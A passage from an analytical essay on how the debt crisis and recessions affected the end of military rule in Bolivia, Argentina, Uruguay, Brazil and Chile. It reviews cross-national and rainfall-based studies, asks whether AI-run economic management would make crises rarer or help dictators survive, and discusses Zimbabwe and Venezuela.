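| Fall in output | About 4 percent | About 11 percent | At least 15 percent | About 6 percent | About 15 percent |
| Inflation in the year of the handover | 124 percent | About 344 percent | About 70 percent | 235 percent | About 26 percent |
| Who broke with the rulers | Mine owners, Santa Cruz, many garrisons | Navy and air force, after the defeat | Ranchers; officers willing to negotiate | Some industrialists from 1978; government-party politicians in 1984 | Hardly anyone until the night of the 1988 plebiscite |
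| Rival causes | Older army quarrels, cocaine, diplomatic isolation | Defeat in the Falklands | Plebiscite lost in a boom; strong parties | The officers' own plan; Maluf's nomination | A vote the constitution required |
| Terms of exit | Weak | Weak | Few trials, but no lasting powers | Strong | Strongest |

Deeper slumps did not bring quicker exits. Bolivia's soldiers left first, although the country lost the least output, and Chile's left last after one of the two deepest slumps. In Uruguay and Brazil, the officers had begun moving toward an exit before output fell, and in Chile the constitution had already scheduled the vote that Pinochet lost. The commanders decided to leave after output had started falling only in Bolivia and Argentina, and Argentina's had also just lost a war.

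### Which parts of the theory hold

Haggard and Kaufman expect business owners to turn against the rulers in a crisis. This clearly happened only in Bolivia, where mine owners and the growers of Santa Cruz worked against García Meza. Argentine industrialists mainly wanted different policies, most Uruguayan firms stayed out of politics, and Brazil's industrialists had published their manifesto during a boom. In Chile the government rescued its business allies and kept their support.

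In Bolivia, Argentina and Chile, protests came before the military had made any commitment to leave power. They helped to win a promise of elections from Torrelio in Bolivia, but Galtieri in Argentina and Pinochet in Chile made no such promise. In Uruguay and Brazil, the largest crowds gathered after the military had announced a timetable for leaving.

The claim that crisis divides the officers is central to the theory, but the cases only partly support it. Officers in all of these countries had quarreled before the recession. It made the quarrels worse in Bolivia and Argentina, but in Chile Pinochet had already removed his main rival.

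A quarrel among officers can start a transition even if none of them wants democracy. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, gives the example of officers who oppose free-market policies but still want the army to govern. The regime's opponents take advantage of the division, their protests deepen it, and the rulers relax their control to limit their losses. He thinks this happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973. This pattern also fits Bolivia in 1981 fairly well, where rebel officers complained about cocaine and corruption and only later accepted an election.

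Divided militaries managed the crisis badly in Bolivia and, after 1980, in Argentina. But more united commands in Uruguay and Chile also kept their currencies overvalued for too long. Military division seems to be a better explanation for why governments could not carry out a recovery program than for why they made the original mistakes.

The prediction about middle-income countries fits the cases least well, because the economy contributed most to the end of military rule in Bolivia, the poorest of the five. The prediction about terms of exit holds for Bolivia, Argentina and Chile, but Brazil's officers left on better terms than predicted. Brazil and Chile also adopted their amnesties during booms that ended years before the handover to civilians.

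### Counting the regimes that stayed

Five countries are not enough to establish how much a crisis raises the chance of a transition. If a region had 20 dictatorships, 18 of them in recession, and six fell for reasons unrelated to the economy, five or six of those would probably have been in recession anyway. Measuring the effect of a crisis requires comparing the share of regimes that fall in bad economic years with the share that fall in good ones.

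*Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change* (Gasiorowski 1995) makes this comparison for the 97 largest Third World countries from the 1950s to the late 1980s. It uses event history analysis, which estimates how likely a regime is to end at a given time if it has lasted until then, so regimes that survive also count as evidence.

One cross-national study that tested recession and inflation separately found that recessions made democracies more likely to break down but had no effect on transitions to democracy. It also found that high inflation made transitions less likely from the 1950s to the early 1970s and may have made them more likely in the late 1980s.

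The finding on recessions counts against Haggard and Kaufman's argument, at least as a general rule. The finding on inflation is more favorable, and it fits the contrast between Bolivia and Chile. Bolivia's government fell during a mild recession with high inflation, while Chile's survived a severe recession with inflation of only 23 percent in 1983. Inflation reduces the real pay of everyone whose wages lag behind prices, including soldiers and civil servants, whereas a recession does the most harm to people who lose their jobs.

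However, Argentina's junta governed without much trouble in 1977 and 1978, when inflation was about 175 percent a year. Uruguay's inflation was only 11 percent just before the crash, two years after voters had rejected the officers' constitution. High inflation is also often a sign of political weakness, because a government that is afraid to raise taxes or cut spending may print money.

The change in inflation's effect over time supports the view of Karen Remmer and Samuel Huntington, whom Gasiorowski cites, that democratization worked differently in the 1980s. One likely reason is that military governments had by then presided over high inflation in several countries, so the armed forces could no longer present themselves as able to fix it.

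### Which came first, the weak regime or the slump?

Gasiorowski's method avoids looking only at regimes that fell, but it does not by itself show that the economy caused the political change. Political uncertainty can also damage the economy, as it did when the choice of Viola worsened the run on the Argentine peso.

Dictatorships may also be prone to deeper slumps. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* classifies 123 developing countries from 1971 to 2016 by their growth and political institutions, and estimates the chances of moving from one combination to another. Under autocracy, output collapses were more likely to deepen and stagnation could turn into collapse, while growth was more likely to last under democracy. The way rulers govern may therefore cause both an economic collapse and their own later fall. A simple comparison would then overstate how much the collapse contributed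 to their fall.

The error can also go the other way. If investors expect a democratic government to be better for business, they may start spending before it takes office. Output then rises just before the transition, which hides the effect of any earlier slump.

### Droughts as an experiment

To get around this problem, economists have looked for slumps that no politician could have caused. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004, since a dictator's weakness may damage the economy but does not affect the rain.

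They compared each country with its own long-run trend and removed anything that affected the whole region in the same year. Where rainfall was 10 percent lower, income per head was about 0.8 percent lower that year. A year later the country's democracy score was 0.146 points higher on a scale from −10 to 10. If rain affects politics only through income, the effect of income is roughly:

*0.146 ÷ 0.8 = 0.18 points for each 1 percent of income lost*

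That is just under 1 percent of the scale. The same fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 3.6 percent a year. When Brückner and Ciccone compared income with democracy directly, without using rainfall, the effect was close to zero. They suggest this is because African income figures are unreliable, people may anticipate reform, and many changes in income are permanent, while a drought is temporary.

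The last reason comes from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a bad year, people have less to lose by rebelling. Rulers could promise them cheaper food but break the promise once the economy recovers. People therefore hold out for a change in who governs, which is harder to reverse. In Haggard and Kaufman's account, by contrast, the losses that matter are those of business owners and military officers.

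Burke and Leigh, two economists who also used the weather, describe the citizen's choice in a simple model. Leaving out some detail, people protest when:

*chance of success × gain from democracy > chance of failure × cost of a failed protest*

If the chance of success is 30 percent, the gain is worth 10 and the cost is 5, the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 3.5, so people stay at home. A recession can lower the cost because people who have lost work or wages give up less income by spending the day at a demonstration. If the cost falls to 4, the right-hand side falls to 2.8 and they protest.

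This assumption is doubtful for Latin America's cities. Uruguayan workers were reluctant to join unions while firms were dismissing people, and Chileans on emergency work schemes could lose their places if they protested. A recession lowers the value of a day's work for people who have lost their jobs, but it can make everyone else value a steady job more.

### How far to trust the rainfall results

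Rain could also affect politics in ways that don't depend on income. Brückner and Ciccone point out that rural families send young men to the cities during a drought, which may make protest easier to organize, and that floods can close the roads protesters need. In countries with smaller farm sectors, where rain should matter less to income, they found that rainfall had no clear effect on either income or democracy. This suggests that rain affects democracy mainly through income.

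The evidence comes from farming countries. Agriculture averaged 44 percent of GDP in the half of the sample where the effect was clear. In the other half, rain barely changed incomes, so the missing effect is little evidence that recessions are harmless to dictators there. *Rainfall Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, a later article on whether such transitions last, covers only the world's most agricultural countries for the same reason.

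The estimates are also rather fragile. The effect of income on the democracy score is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. When rainfall is measured with gauges on the ground instead, it has no significant effect on income in these years. Brückner and Ciccone attribute this to the decline in working gauges, from an average of 40 per country in the 1960s to eight after 2000. That explanation is reasonable, but the result still depends on which rainfall data are used.

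Their estimate that a recession raises the chance of a democratic transition in the following year by 23.5 percentage points cannot hold for recessions in general. They define a recession as any year in which income is below the country's trend, after allowing for shocks common to the region, so about half of all years should qualify. If each of those years raised the chance by 23.5 points, transitions would happen in at least 12 percent of years on average, more than three times the actual rate. The estimate might still be right for slumps caused by drought, which are a small share of the total.

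### Falling export prices

Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, used a broader sample of 154 countries between 1963 and 2007. Besides rainfall, they used temperature and the world prices of each country's export commodities. They counted a democratic change when a country's score on the same scale began a rise of at least three points within three years. Their main results cover 118 such changes in 2,897 country-years, or about 4 percent a year.

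According to Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010), a short account of the article, a recession that cut growth by 6 percentage points raised the chance of significant reform in the next year from 4 to 12 percent. By a rough calculation, if income per head fell by 5 percent a year for three years instead of growing by 5 percent, the annual chance of reform would rise from about 4 to about 17 percent, and the chance over all three years would rise from 12 to about 44 percent. So even if this large estimate applied to Latin America, a dictator would be more likely than not to get through such a slump without significant reform, and the survival of Chile's dictatorship would not be very surprising.

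But most of the effect comes from the weather. Using commodity prices alone, Burke and Leigh found almost no effect. When they measured growth by GDP, this result was uninformative because prices predicted GDP growth too weakly. They also tried gross domestic income, which accounts for what a country's exports will buy abroad. Commodity prices predicted this measure well, and the effect on democratic change was still close to zero. A price fall that cut income growth by 6 percentage points would have raised the chance of democratic change by about 0.1 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an increase of much more than 1 point.

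This is a problem for the debt-crisis explanation, because the shock of 1982 was more like a fall in export prices than a drought. A failed harvest directly hurts millions of farmers. When the price of copper falls, mining companies and the treasury lose money first, and a government with good credit can borrow until prices recover. That may be why price falls rarely bring reform. But in 1982 governments could not borrow, and we cannot learn from the weather or price data what happens when lenders refuse everyone at once.

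The results also give little support to the idea that middle-income countries are the most vulnerable. In the poorer half of the sample, each point of lost growth raised the chance of reform by 1.4 points. In the richer half, which includes most of Latin America, the estimate was half as large and not statistically different from zero. But it was so imprecise that the true effect could be at least as large as in the poorer half.

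### One shock and many neighbors

High American interest rates, falling export prices and the halt in bank lending hit nearly all of Latin America at the same time. Other changes did too, including a more critical American attitude to some dictators and the example of neighbors whose generals had just left power. If every country has a recession in 1982 and several generals leave power soon afterward, researchers cannot tell from the statistics which of these changes was responsible.

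The usual solution is to compare countries in the same year, so that influences common to all of them cancel out. Both rainfall studies need this comparison. Brückner and Ciccone list droughts that came before free elections in Madagascar and Mali and a multiparty constitution in Mozambique, but all three changes came in the early 1990s, when many African dictatorships were opening up. Only a comparison with other African countries in those years can suggest that the droughts mattered.

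If this solution is applied to Latin America, and only differences between countries within 1982 count, then Chile and Uruguay, where output fell most, should have had the earliest transitions. They did not, so growth explains very little in this comparison. But the halt in lending was the largest economic event of the decade, and removing it from the analysis may remove the cause that historians most want to measure.

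Neighbors may also influence one another directly, as the collapse of Argentina's regime and the trials that followed influenced both sides in Uruguay. Five transitions in one region are therefore not independent tests. Burke and Leigh allowed for this by including the share of democracies in each country's region. In their ordinary regressions, a more democratic region did not clearly make a dictatorship more likely to open up, but it did make moves toward autocracy less likely. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of democracies lowered the annual chance of such a move by about 0.8 points.

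In *Democracies and Dictatorships in Latin America*, a study of 20 countries over the twentieth century, Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán give more weight to the regional political climate, how radical the main political groups were and how much those groups valued democracy for its own sake than to economic performance. Their argument explains better than the debt crisis does why the Depression of the 1930s brought soldiers to power and the depression of the 1980s did not. But it does not explain why those groups came to value democracy when they did. Mainwaring had earlier attributed the change among intellectuals to repression, as many of them had seen friends killed.

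### What counts as a transition

Studies disagree partly because they count different events. A crisis can remove a ruler without ending the regime. Bolivia's officers replaced García Meza with another general, and Argentina's replaced Viola with Galtieri. Neither change brought democracy closer at the time. If crises mostly replace rulers in this way, a study of coups will find that the economy matters a great deal, while a study of democratization may find no effect.

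A crisis can also help an elected president become a dictator. *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within* argues that crises give leaders a chance to change the regime in a direction they already wanted. Peru's Alberto Fujimori, who won office in 1990 during hyperinflation, closed Congress two years later with wide public support.

Mainwaring separates liberalization, which means less repression and more civil liberty under the same rulers, from democratization, which replaces the regime. He notes that rulers may liberalize because they have failed or because they have succeeded so well that they see little risk. Geisel's opening in Brazil was liberalization after success. A dataset that records only Brazil's change of government in 1985 will show a transition soon after a recession, although the process began during a boom in 1974.

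The weather studies measure effects over a year or two, so they are mostly about timing. As Good Authority notes, a slump may determine when a regime changes without determining whether the country eventually becomes democratic. In Uruguay and Brazil, even the handover date did not change.

Averages may also hide opposite effects. In *Dictators and Democrats* (2016), Haggard and Kaufman examined the history of each transition between 1980 and 2008 and concluded that mass protest over inequality and exclusion had driven only a little over half of them. A government's lack of money might matter most when rulers bargain among themselves, while falling wages might matter most when protesters force them out. A single estimate for all transitions may therefore describe neither kind accurately.

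### Why some regimes could absorb the shock

More recent research examines when economic crises bring down dictatorships. Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, calls the relationship conditional, and he later found that natural resource income strongly affects whether a crisis leads to a ruler's irregular removal. Pavlova's dissertation on financial crises finds that the danger to autocrats varies with the type of crisis and that some policy responses prolong their rule. Chile's rescue of its indebted firms looks like one of these responses.

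Min Tang, Narisong Huhe and Qiang Zhou studied 106 countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that the effect of a crisis depends on how much the state controls the economy. The Latin American cases suggest that state control can either strengthen or weaken a regime. It gives rulers jobs and credit they can use to keep supporters loyal, as in Chile after the state took over the banks. It also makes them responsible for whatever goes wrong, and in Brazil it was private firms' main complaint against the regime.

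The effect of a crisis also depends on the type of regime. By Barbara Geddes' count, military regimes lasted roughly nine years on average and single-party regimes more than 20. She argues that most officers fear a split in the army more than losing office. If enough of them want to return to barracks, the rest will go along rather than fight their colleagues. In a ruling party, a faction that loses an argument is usually still better off staying. A recession that divides officers can therefore end a military regime, while a similar dispute in a ruling party may lead only to a change of cabinet.

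Mexico's ruling party is the best example of a regime that survived the same crisis. Inflation reached almost 100 percent in 1982 and output fell by about 4 percent in 1983, figures close to Bolivia's, yet the party governed until 2000, when it lost an election in a year of strong growth. It had a new presidential candidate every six years, and the main unions belonged to it. The two longest-lived military regimes in this history also had some protection of this kind, since Brazil's generals had a party and Chile's had a single leader whom they could not easily replace.

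Elected governments faced the same shock. Costa Rica stopped paying its foreign banks in 1981 and lost about 7 percent of its output in 1982, and Venezuela had to devalue in 1983. Voters in both countries put the opposition into office at the next election, and democracy survived. Mainwaring wrote in 1989 that Latin America had never before had so many democratic governments last for so long. One would have expected fewer to last, given Gasiorowski's finding that recessions endanger democracies. Mainwaring argued that the armed forces were reluctant to take power again because they knew they had helped to cause the crisis and had no new answers to it.

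## Would AI-run economic management make such crises rarer?

All five military governments lost support because of the slumps of the early 1980s, even where the slumps did not bring them down. Under AI-run economic management, which no government has tried, AI systems would set or largely determine budgets, borrowing, interest rates and the exchange rate. Whether this would prevent such slumps depends on what caused them and on how well AI systems can now foresee and manage similar trouble.

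### What better management could have changed

Some of the damage in the 1980s came from abroad, some from mistaken forecasts, and some from policies that rulers kept for political reasons despite knowing the risks.

Better economic management could have left Argentina or Bolivia less exposed, but it could not have stopped the Federal Reserve from raising interest rates or made foreign banks keep lending after August 1982. Better policy has since helped emerging economies withstand such shocks without AI. In a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, Bolhuis, Grigoli and colleagues (2025) compare how 26 of these economies fared, before and after 2010, in periods when global investors avoided risk. By the later period, central banks had become more independent and more countries had flexible exchange rates and limits on foreign-currency debt. The researchers attribute 0.5 percentage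 points more growth and 0.6 points less inflation in a typical episode to better policy. Luck, in the form of easier conditions abroad, added another 0.5 points of growth.

The chapter's simulations suggest larger gains in a severe shock. When nervous investors push a currency down by 10 percent, a country with strong policy institutions loses 85 percent less output over the next year than one with weak institutions. Healthier balance sheets also halve the risk of a sudden stop, an abrupt reversal of foreign lending like the one in 1982. AI would have to improve on the record of countries with strong institutions, which is much harder than doing better than Argentina's junta.

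Mistaken forecasts mattered less than they might seem to, because a finance ministry could calculate what its payments would be if LIBOR doubled without predicting when interest rates would rise. Other risks were harder to see. Uruguay's officials would have had to work out how much of their country's boom depended on Argentina's overvalued currency, and a good model might have helped them.

Politics explains many of the worst decisions, and a more accurate forecast would not have given the rulers discussed here a reason to choose differently. Bolivia's governments ran deficits in good years, and Geisel borrowed abroad to keep Brazil growing after the oil shock. Argentina's central bank could see its reserves falling throughout 1980, yet the government kept the tablita. García Meza would not devalue because he was too weak to survive the reaction.

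The line between error and politics is often blurred, since a minister who wants to keep spending will tend to believe the optimistic forecast.

### The debt rule with foresight

The debt-ratio rule gives a rough idea of what foresight was worth. In the earlier example, 6 percent real interest, a 50 percent real depreciation and a 3 percent fall in output raised a country's dollar debt from 40 to about 66 percent of GDP in a year. Suppose instead that its government had foreseen the rise in interest rates and borrowed less, so that it owed only 25 percent when the shock came:

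*25 × 1.06 × 1.50 ÷ 0.97 = 41.0*

The country now ends the year about where the other one began, which is a great improvement. But its debt has still grown by the same 64 percent, because the rule multiplies whatever debt a country has. To hold the ratio at 25 percent, the government would need a primary surplus of 16 percent of GDP during a recession.

The table varies the example. Output falls by 3 percent and the primary budget is in balance in every row.

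| What the government did | Debt before, percent of GDP | Real interest, percent | Real depreciation, percent | Debt after, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 6 | 50 | 65.6 |
| Fixed its interest rate in advance | 40 | 2 | 50 | 63.1 |
| Borrowed less | 25 | 6 | 50 | 41.0 |
| Borrowed less and avoided an overvalued currency | 25 | 6 | 20 | 32.8 |

Fixing the interest rate in advance saves only 2.5 points in the first year, although the saving would grow if rates stayed high. Borrowing less and keeping the currency competitive matter much more, but both were unpopular. To end up owing 15 percent of GDP less, a government would have had to borrow about 3 percent of GDP less each year for five years, ignoring interest and growth. That annual reduction is about equal to Bolivia's average primary deficit under Banzer. The government would have given up this spending while its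 neighbors boomed on cheap credit.

Low public debt would not have been enough either, as the cost of rescuing banks and private borrowers in Uruguay and Chile showed. An AI system that controlled the budget but ignored the banks would have missed the main danger in Chile.

### Warnings and false alarms

Economists have tried for decades to predict such crises from statistics, and machine learning has improved the results. Hellwig (2021), in *Predicting Fiscal Crises*, tested several methods on data from 188 countries. He defined a fiscal crisis as a default, very high inflation, an unusually large rescue loan or a loss of market access. Each method had to predict a given year's crises using only data from earlier years, as a forecaster at the time would have had to.

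One way to test a method of predicting crises is to take pairs of countries, one about to enter a crisis and one not, and count how often the method gives the first a higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. In advanced and emerging economies, a simple average of past crisis rates, for the country and for the world, was right about 74 percent of the time. A standard regression, of the kind policymakers have long relied on, was right about 70 percent of the time on a slightly smaller sample. The best method was a random forest, which averages the results of thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts countries by criteria such as whether foreign debt is above a certain level.

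External debt and the current account were among the most useful predictors, and government deficits were surprisingly weak ones. This fits Chile in 1982 well, when it had a large current account deficit and a sound budget. But the models learned this partly from the debt crises of the 1980s. A random forest built in 1979 would have had few comparable cases to learn from.

Even a good warning system produces many false alarms, because crises are uncommon. In Hellwig's test period of 2001–15, 301 of 1,878 observations came within two years before a crisis. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of these and gives a false alarm for 20 percent of the rest. It would give 241 correct warnings and 315 false ones, so more than half its warnings would be false.

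Acting on a warning can still make sense if:

*chance of a crisis × loss avoided > cost of the precaution*

If a crisis would cost 10 percent of a year's output and precautions would halve that loss, a warning that is right 43 percent of the time justifies spending up to about 2.2 percent of output on precautions. A president who expects to leave office before the crisis would not make this calculation, because he would bear the cost of the precautions and his successor would get the benefit.

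A high overall accuracy rate can also mislead. Bei and Zhu (2026), in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*, tested models of US recessions, which they treat as crises. In forecasts six months ahead, one model was right 91 percent of the time because it almost never predicted a recession. In their tests, simple regressions did better than deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI. Deep learning needs many examples, and there have been few recessions. The IMF had a similar experience in limited experiments with neural networks for its 2021 manual on country risk. Its data on 53 emerging economies over 28 years contain 183 sudden stops, and more computing power cannot increase that number.

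No method is best for every kind of crisis. In the IMF's comparisons, random forests did best for fiscal and financial crises, but a much older method, which checks whether single indicators have crossed a danger level, worked best for sudden stops. The IMF also found that the danger from external debt depends critically on global interest rates, as borrowers learned in 1982. *Assessing Macro-Fiscal Risk for Latin American and Caribbean Countries* (Valencia, Díaz and Parra, 2022) combines the older method with machine learning to warn of fiscal stress in the region.

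Warnings also tend to be less reliable the further ahead they are made. *Predicting IMF-Supported Programs* (Batsuuri, He and colleagues, 2024) found that the models that best predicted IMF lending in the near and medium term often did worse over the long term. But governments need the early warnings most, because reducing a debt takes years.

The timing of some crises may be impossible to predict, because a run can begin whenever enough savers expect one. A warning can also prevent the crisis it predicts and then look like a false alarm.

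Detecting a downturn after it has begun is easier. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), classifiers chosen with data up to 1985 and then left unchanged detected all four US recessions between 1990 and 2020, on average one month after the start and six months before the committee that dates recessions announced them. They also put the probability of a recession at 75 percent in August 2024, apparently a false alarm. Early detection could help a central bank decide when to cut interest rates. It would have helped Argentina less in March 1981, when the recession was already obvious and the central bank had lost most of the dollars it needed.

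### Language models as economic forecasters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process speeches and news reports as well as statistics. Their forecasts are hard to test on past events because their training data may include the outcome. For example, a model that "predicts" the 1981 collapse of the Argentine peso may be repeating accounts of it from that data.

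Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether language models' macroeconomic forecasts relied on knowledge of later events by changing the date in the prompt and comparing the answers. None of the models they tested passed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found similar evidence in forecasts for individual companies. Forecasts were more accurate when the model was more likely to remember the outcome, and this advantage faded for events after the end of the training data. The models may still forecast well, but their record on past crises cannot prove it. Proof would require forecasts made before the outcome, which take years to accumulate for events as rare as debt crises.

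In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) had several language-model agents read economic data, debate and vote like members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. They report that the system predicted the committee's decisions with 93.75 percent accuracy for 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Always predicting no change would have been right at nine. But accuracy here measures only agreement with the committee, so the system would score just as well if the committee's decisions were bad. For example, a system that perfectly matched the decisions of Argentina's economic team in 1980 would have kept the tablita.

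Language models can also help officials word public statements. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) describes 30 simulated traders who read transcripts of the European Central Bank's press conferences and forecast interest rates. When their forecasts differed more, markets tended to be more volatile afterward, with a correlation of about 0.5. A central bank could use such simulations to compare drafts of a statement, though this correlation leaves most of the variation in volatility unexplained.

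None of these systems has had to choose an economic policy and deal with its effects. A model that forecasts fiscal crises can identify countries that resemble past defaulters, but it cannot determine whether a devaluation or a spending cut would help, because it finds predictors rather than causes. A system that ran the economy would need to predict the effects of its own policies. It would also need to predict how savers, unions and foreign lenders would react to a government run this way, and there are no past examples of those reactions to learn from.

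### Fewer crises, or the same crisis everywhere

Better forecasts for each bank or government could still make the whole financial system more fragile. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) analyzes this with game theory, because each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. A bank that expects others to keep lending can profit by lending too, but if it expects them to pull out, it wants to leave first. AI systems trained on the same data are likely to reach the same conclusion at about the same time and act on it immediately. In a small shock, they steady the market by quickly spotting underpriced assets. In a large one, they all sell, which makes the crisis faster and more severe.

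Suppose ten banks lend to a country, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of wrongly deciding to pull out. If their mistakes are independent, five or more will pull out in the same year about once in 600 years. If all ten rely on the same model, they will all pull out together about once in ten years, even though no single bank makes more mistakes. Even if the shared model has only a 2 percent chance of being wrong each year, the country will lose all its lenders about once in 50 years.

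*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) builds a related model, in which shared training data and similar designs lead institutions to make the same errors. The paper predicts that the returns of institutions using AI will move more closely together under stress, whereas in crashes caused by borrowed money, returns usually drift apart because each institution has to sell different assets at a different time. It estimates that losses in a crash would be 18 to 54 percent above what economic conditions alone would cause, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. It also predicts that institutions will return to human judgment more slowly than they gave it up, because people who rely on the systems lose some of their own skill.

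These are predictions from models, and the 1980s give some reason to doubt that AI would make the problem much worse. Human advisers can be as alike as AI systems. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile all adopted a tablita in 1978 because their economists shared the same ideas, and hundreds of banks cut off lending to Latin America in 1982 without using AI. If governments and banks used AI systems with different designs and data, their mistakes might even become more varied, but this is unlikely if most of them rent the same few AI models.

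The danger from speed is harder to dismiss. In August 1982 the US government needed 48 hours to arrange Mexico's rescue. If automated investors had emptied the central bank's reserves in an afternoon, the money would have come too late. Governments could prepare by agreeing on credit lines in advance, as some emerging economies already do with the IMF, or by using AI themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that the quality of the authorities' response directly affects how likely a crisis is. So AI could plausibly make ordinary recessions and debt problems less frequent but the remaining crises more sudden and widespread.

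### What a planner cannot know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek objected to letting any central authority manage an economy. He argued that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people. A shoemaker, for example, knows which supplier is unreliable and which customers would pay more. Prices reflect such details without anyone having to report them.

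Hayek's objection is weaker against AI-run economic management than against full central planning, since firms would still set their own prices. But the exchange rate is a price too, and in Argentina the government set it. Exporters learned from their lost orders that the peso was overvalued, while the government kept to its schedule of devaluations. An AI system with daily access to tax, customs and payment records might have noticed the lost orders within weeks. Hayek's objection is partly about the difficulty of gathering and processing information, and computers have made both much easier.

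They have done less about people changing their behavior when someone acts on the information. If a system gives cheap credit to firms that report losses, more firms will report losses. No record can show what savers will do next month if they have not decided yet and their decision depends on what they expect the system to do.

In dictatorships, officials are also afraid to report bad news. Bolivia's state enterprises often left investment out of their accounts. Brazil's government understated inflation in 1973 and used the false figure to hold down wages. Because Uruguay's generals were poorly informed about public opinion, they held a plebiscite that they lost. These governments had also silenced many of the newspapers, unions and opposition politicians who might have corrected them.

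An AI system has no career to protect, but it would get much of its data from people who do. It could catch some lies by comparing sources, for example if a factory reported record output while using less electricity. It would be less useful against a false figure that the ruler himself wanted, as in Brazil, because he could decide which data the system received, or replace it if its results kept contradicting him.

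### Advice and refusal

AI now has an advisory role in economic policy. The IMF manual keeps its country teams' judgment central to the final assessment of risk, and the models come with charts showing which variables raised or lowered a country's score. Danielsson and Uthemann find financial authorities cautious about AI, and no central bank has publicly given an AI system control of its interest rate.

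An AI adviser can help a ruler who wants to avoid a crisis but does not know how, but it does little when the ruler knows the risk and accepts it. To prevent the political mistakes of the 1980s, an AI system would have needed the power to refuse government orders, for example by controlling the central bank's accounts and declining to create money to cover a deficit.

Independent central banks already do something similar by law. According to Bolhuis and colleagues, central banks in emerging economies used to loosen policy when governments spent more, but now tend to raise interest rates. Rules that limit budget deficits have worked less well. Governments often break them, and debt has built up as a result, especially in Latin America. An AI system that could refuse to finance a deficit would probably meet more resistance over military budgets and public wages than over interest rates.

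Giving an AI system a veto might have calmed Argentina's savers before Viola took office, because no new president could easily have changed the exchange-rate policy. However, it could also have locked in the tablita, much as Pinochet's secure hold on power let him keep Chile's fixed exchange rate too long. Everyone would also have to live with the effects of the system's false alarms, whereas a minister can ignore an adviser that is often wrong.

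A dictator also probably wouldn't let the system refuse him for long. A junta that can dismiss a central banker can order technicians to replace the software. The refusal would last only if overriding it hurt the junta more than accepting it, perhaps because foreign lenders would immediately stop lending. A ruler about to lose power might override it anyway. García Meza lost American aid and IMF loans and still tried to stay in power.

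### From fewer crises to longer rule

None of this research measures whether AI would keep dictators in power, but the history suggests a fairly small effect. Under Burke and Leigh's large estimate, a severe recession raises the chance of significant democratic reform in the next year from 4 to 12 percent. If better management reduced such recessions from once in ten years to once in twenty, the average annual chance of reform would fall from 4.8 to 4.4 percent, and a dictatorship's chance of lasting 20 years without reform would rise from about 37 to 41 percent.

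The real effect could be smaller, because that estimate is based mostly on the weather. It could also be larger, because a debt crisis lasts for years and cuts off the foreign credit a government might otherwise use to buy support.

If crises became rarer but struck many countries at once, several dictatorships could lose access to credit in the same month, and the fall of one might encourage the opposition in others. Prosperity can also lead rulers to loosen their control, as Geisel did in Brazil. A military government that avoided debt crises might still give up power, but its officers would probably leave later and on better terms.

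## Would a regime indifferent to popular welfare respond to economic failure?

Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela stayed in power through slumps far deeper than the one Pinochet survived in Chile. Neither ignored the economy completely, but both shielded their security forces before anyone else. AI systems might eventually do the work of most soldiers and workers, and a ruler with such systems would need to protect fewer people. Whether he would still respond to economic failure depends on what the systems need to run and who can withhold it.

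### Zimbabwe to 2008

Zimbabwe's crisis began around 1999, and the seizure of white-owned farms from 2000 made it much worse. *Exit During Crisis* (Wright 2010) reports that GDP per head fell from $675 in 1998 to $409 in 2006, a drop of 39 percent, and output kept falling for two more years. The central bank printed money to cover the government's costs. Official inflation reached 231 million percent a year in July 2008, and by November prices were doubling about once a day.

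Nobody knows how many people left. Some observers put the number at up to three million, nearly a quarter of the pre-crisis population. UN figures show a net loss of only about 225,000 between 1995 and 2005, but they probably miss many people who crossed into South Africa illegally.

Mugabe gave some of the seized farms to senior officers. His government also sold dollars to favored buyers at the official price, as Venezuela's did later. The collapse of Zimbabwe's currency destroyed the value of ordinary wages but made this favor worth more. If the market price of a dollar is twice the official price, someone who buys $1,000 at the official price makes a profit worth $500. If it is ten times the official price, the profit is $900.

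In March 2008 Mugabe lost the first round of a presidential election to Morgan Tsvangirai. Soldiers and militias then attacked opposition supporters until Tsvangirai withdrew from the runoff. But the government could not protect its soldiers from hyperinflation indefinitely, and in December soldiers who could not withdraw their pay from the banks rioted in Harare, the capital. By February 2009 the state had begun paying soldiers and officials in US dollars, and Tsvangirai was prime minister in a coalition government.

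The two sides had agreed on the coalition in September, under pressure from neighboring countries, so the riot did not cause it. The timing still suggests that economic failure became more urgent for the regime once it affected soldiers. Mugabe kept control of the army and remained president until November 2017, when his generals removed him in a quarrel over the succession.

### Venezuela after 2013

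Oil provides almost all of Venezuela's export income. Its price fell by more than half from mid-2014, when the state oil company was already badly run. US sanctions later cut off loans and the country's main export market. By most estimates, the economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2020. Inflation was around 130,000 percent in 2018, and more than seven million people, about a quarter of the population, eventually left.

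Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, put military officers in charge of food distribution, a mining company and, for a time, the state oil company. Controlling scarce food was worth more to them than a salary in a collapsing currency. Military counterintelligence watched the officers and arrested suspected plotters. When the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise up in April 2019, few soldiers joined him, although many lower-ranking soldiers had deserted because their pay bought so little.

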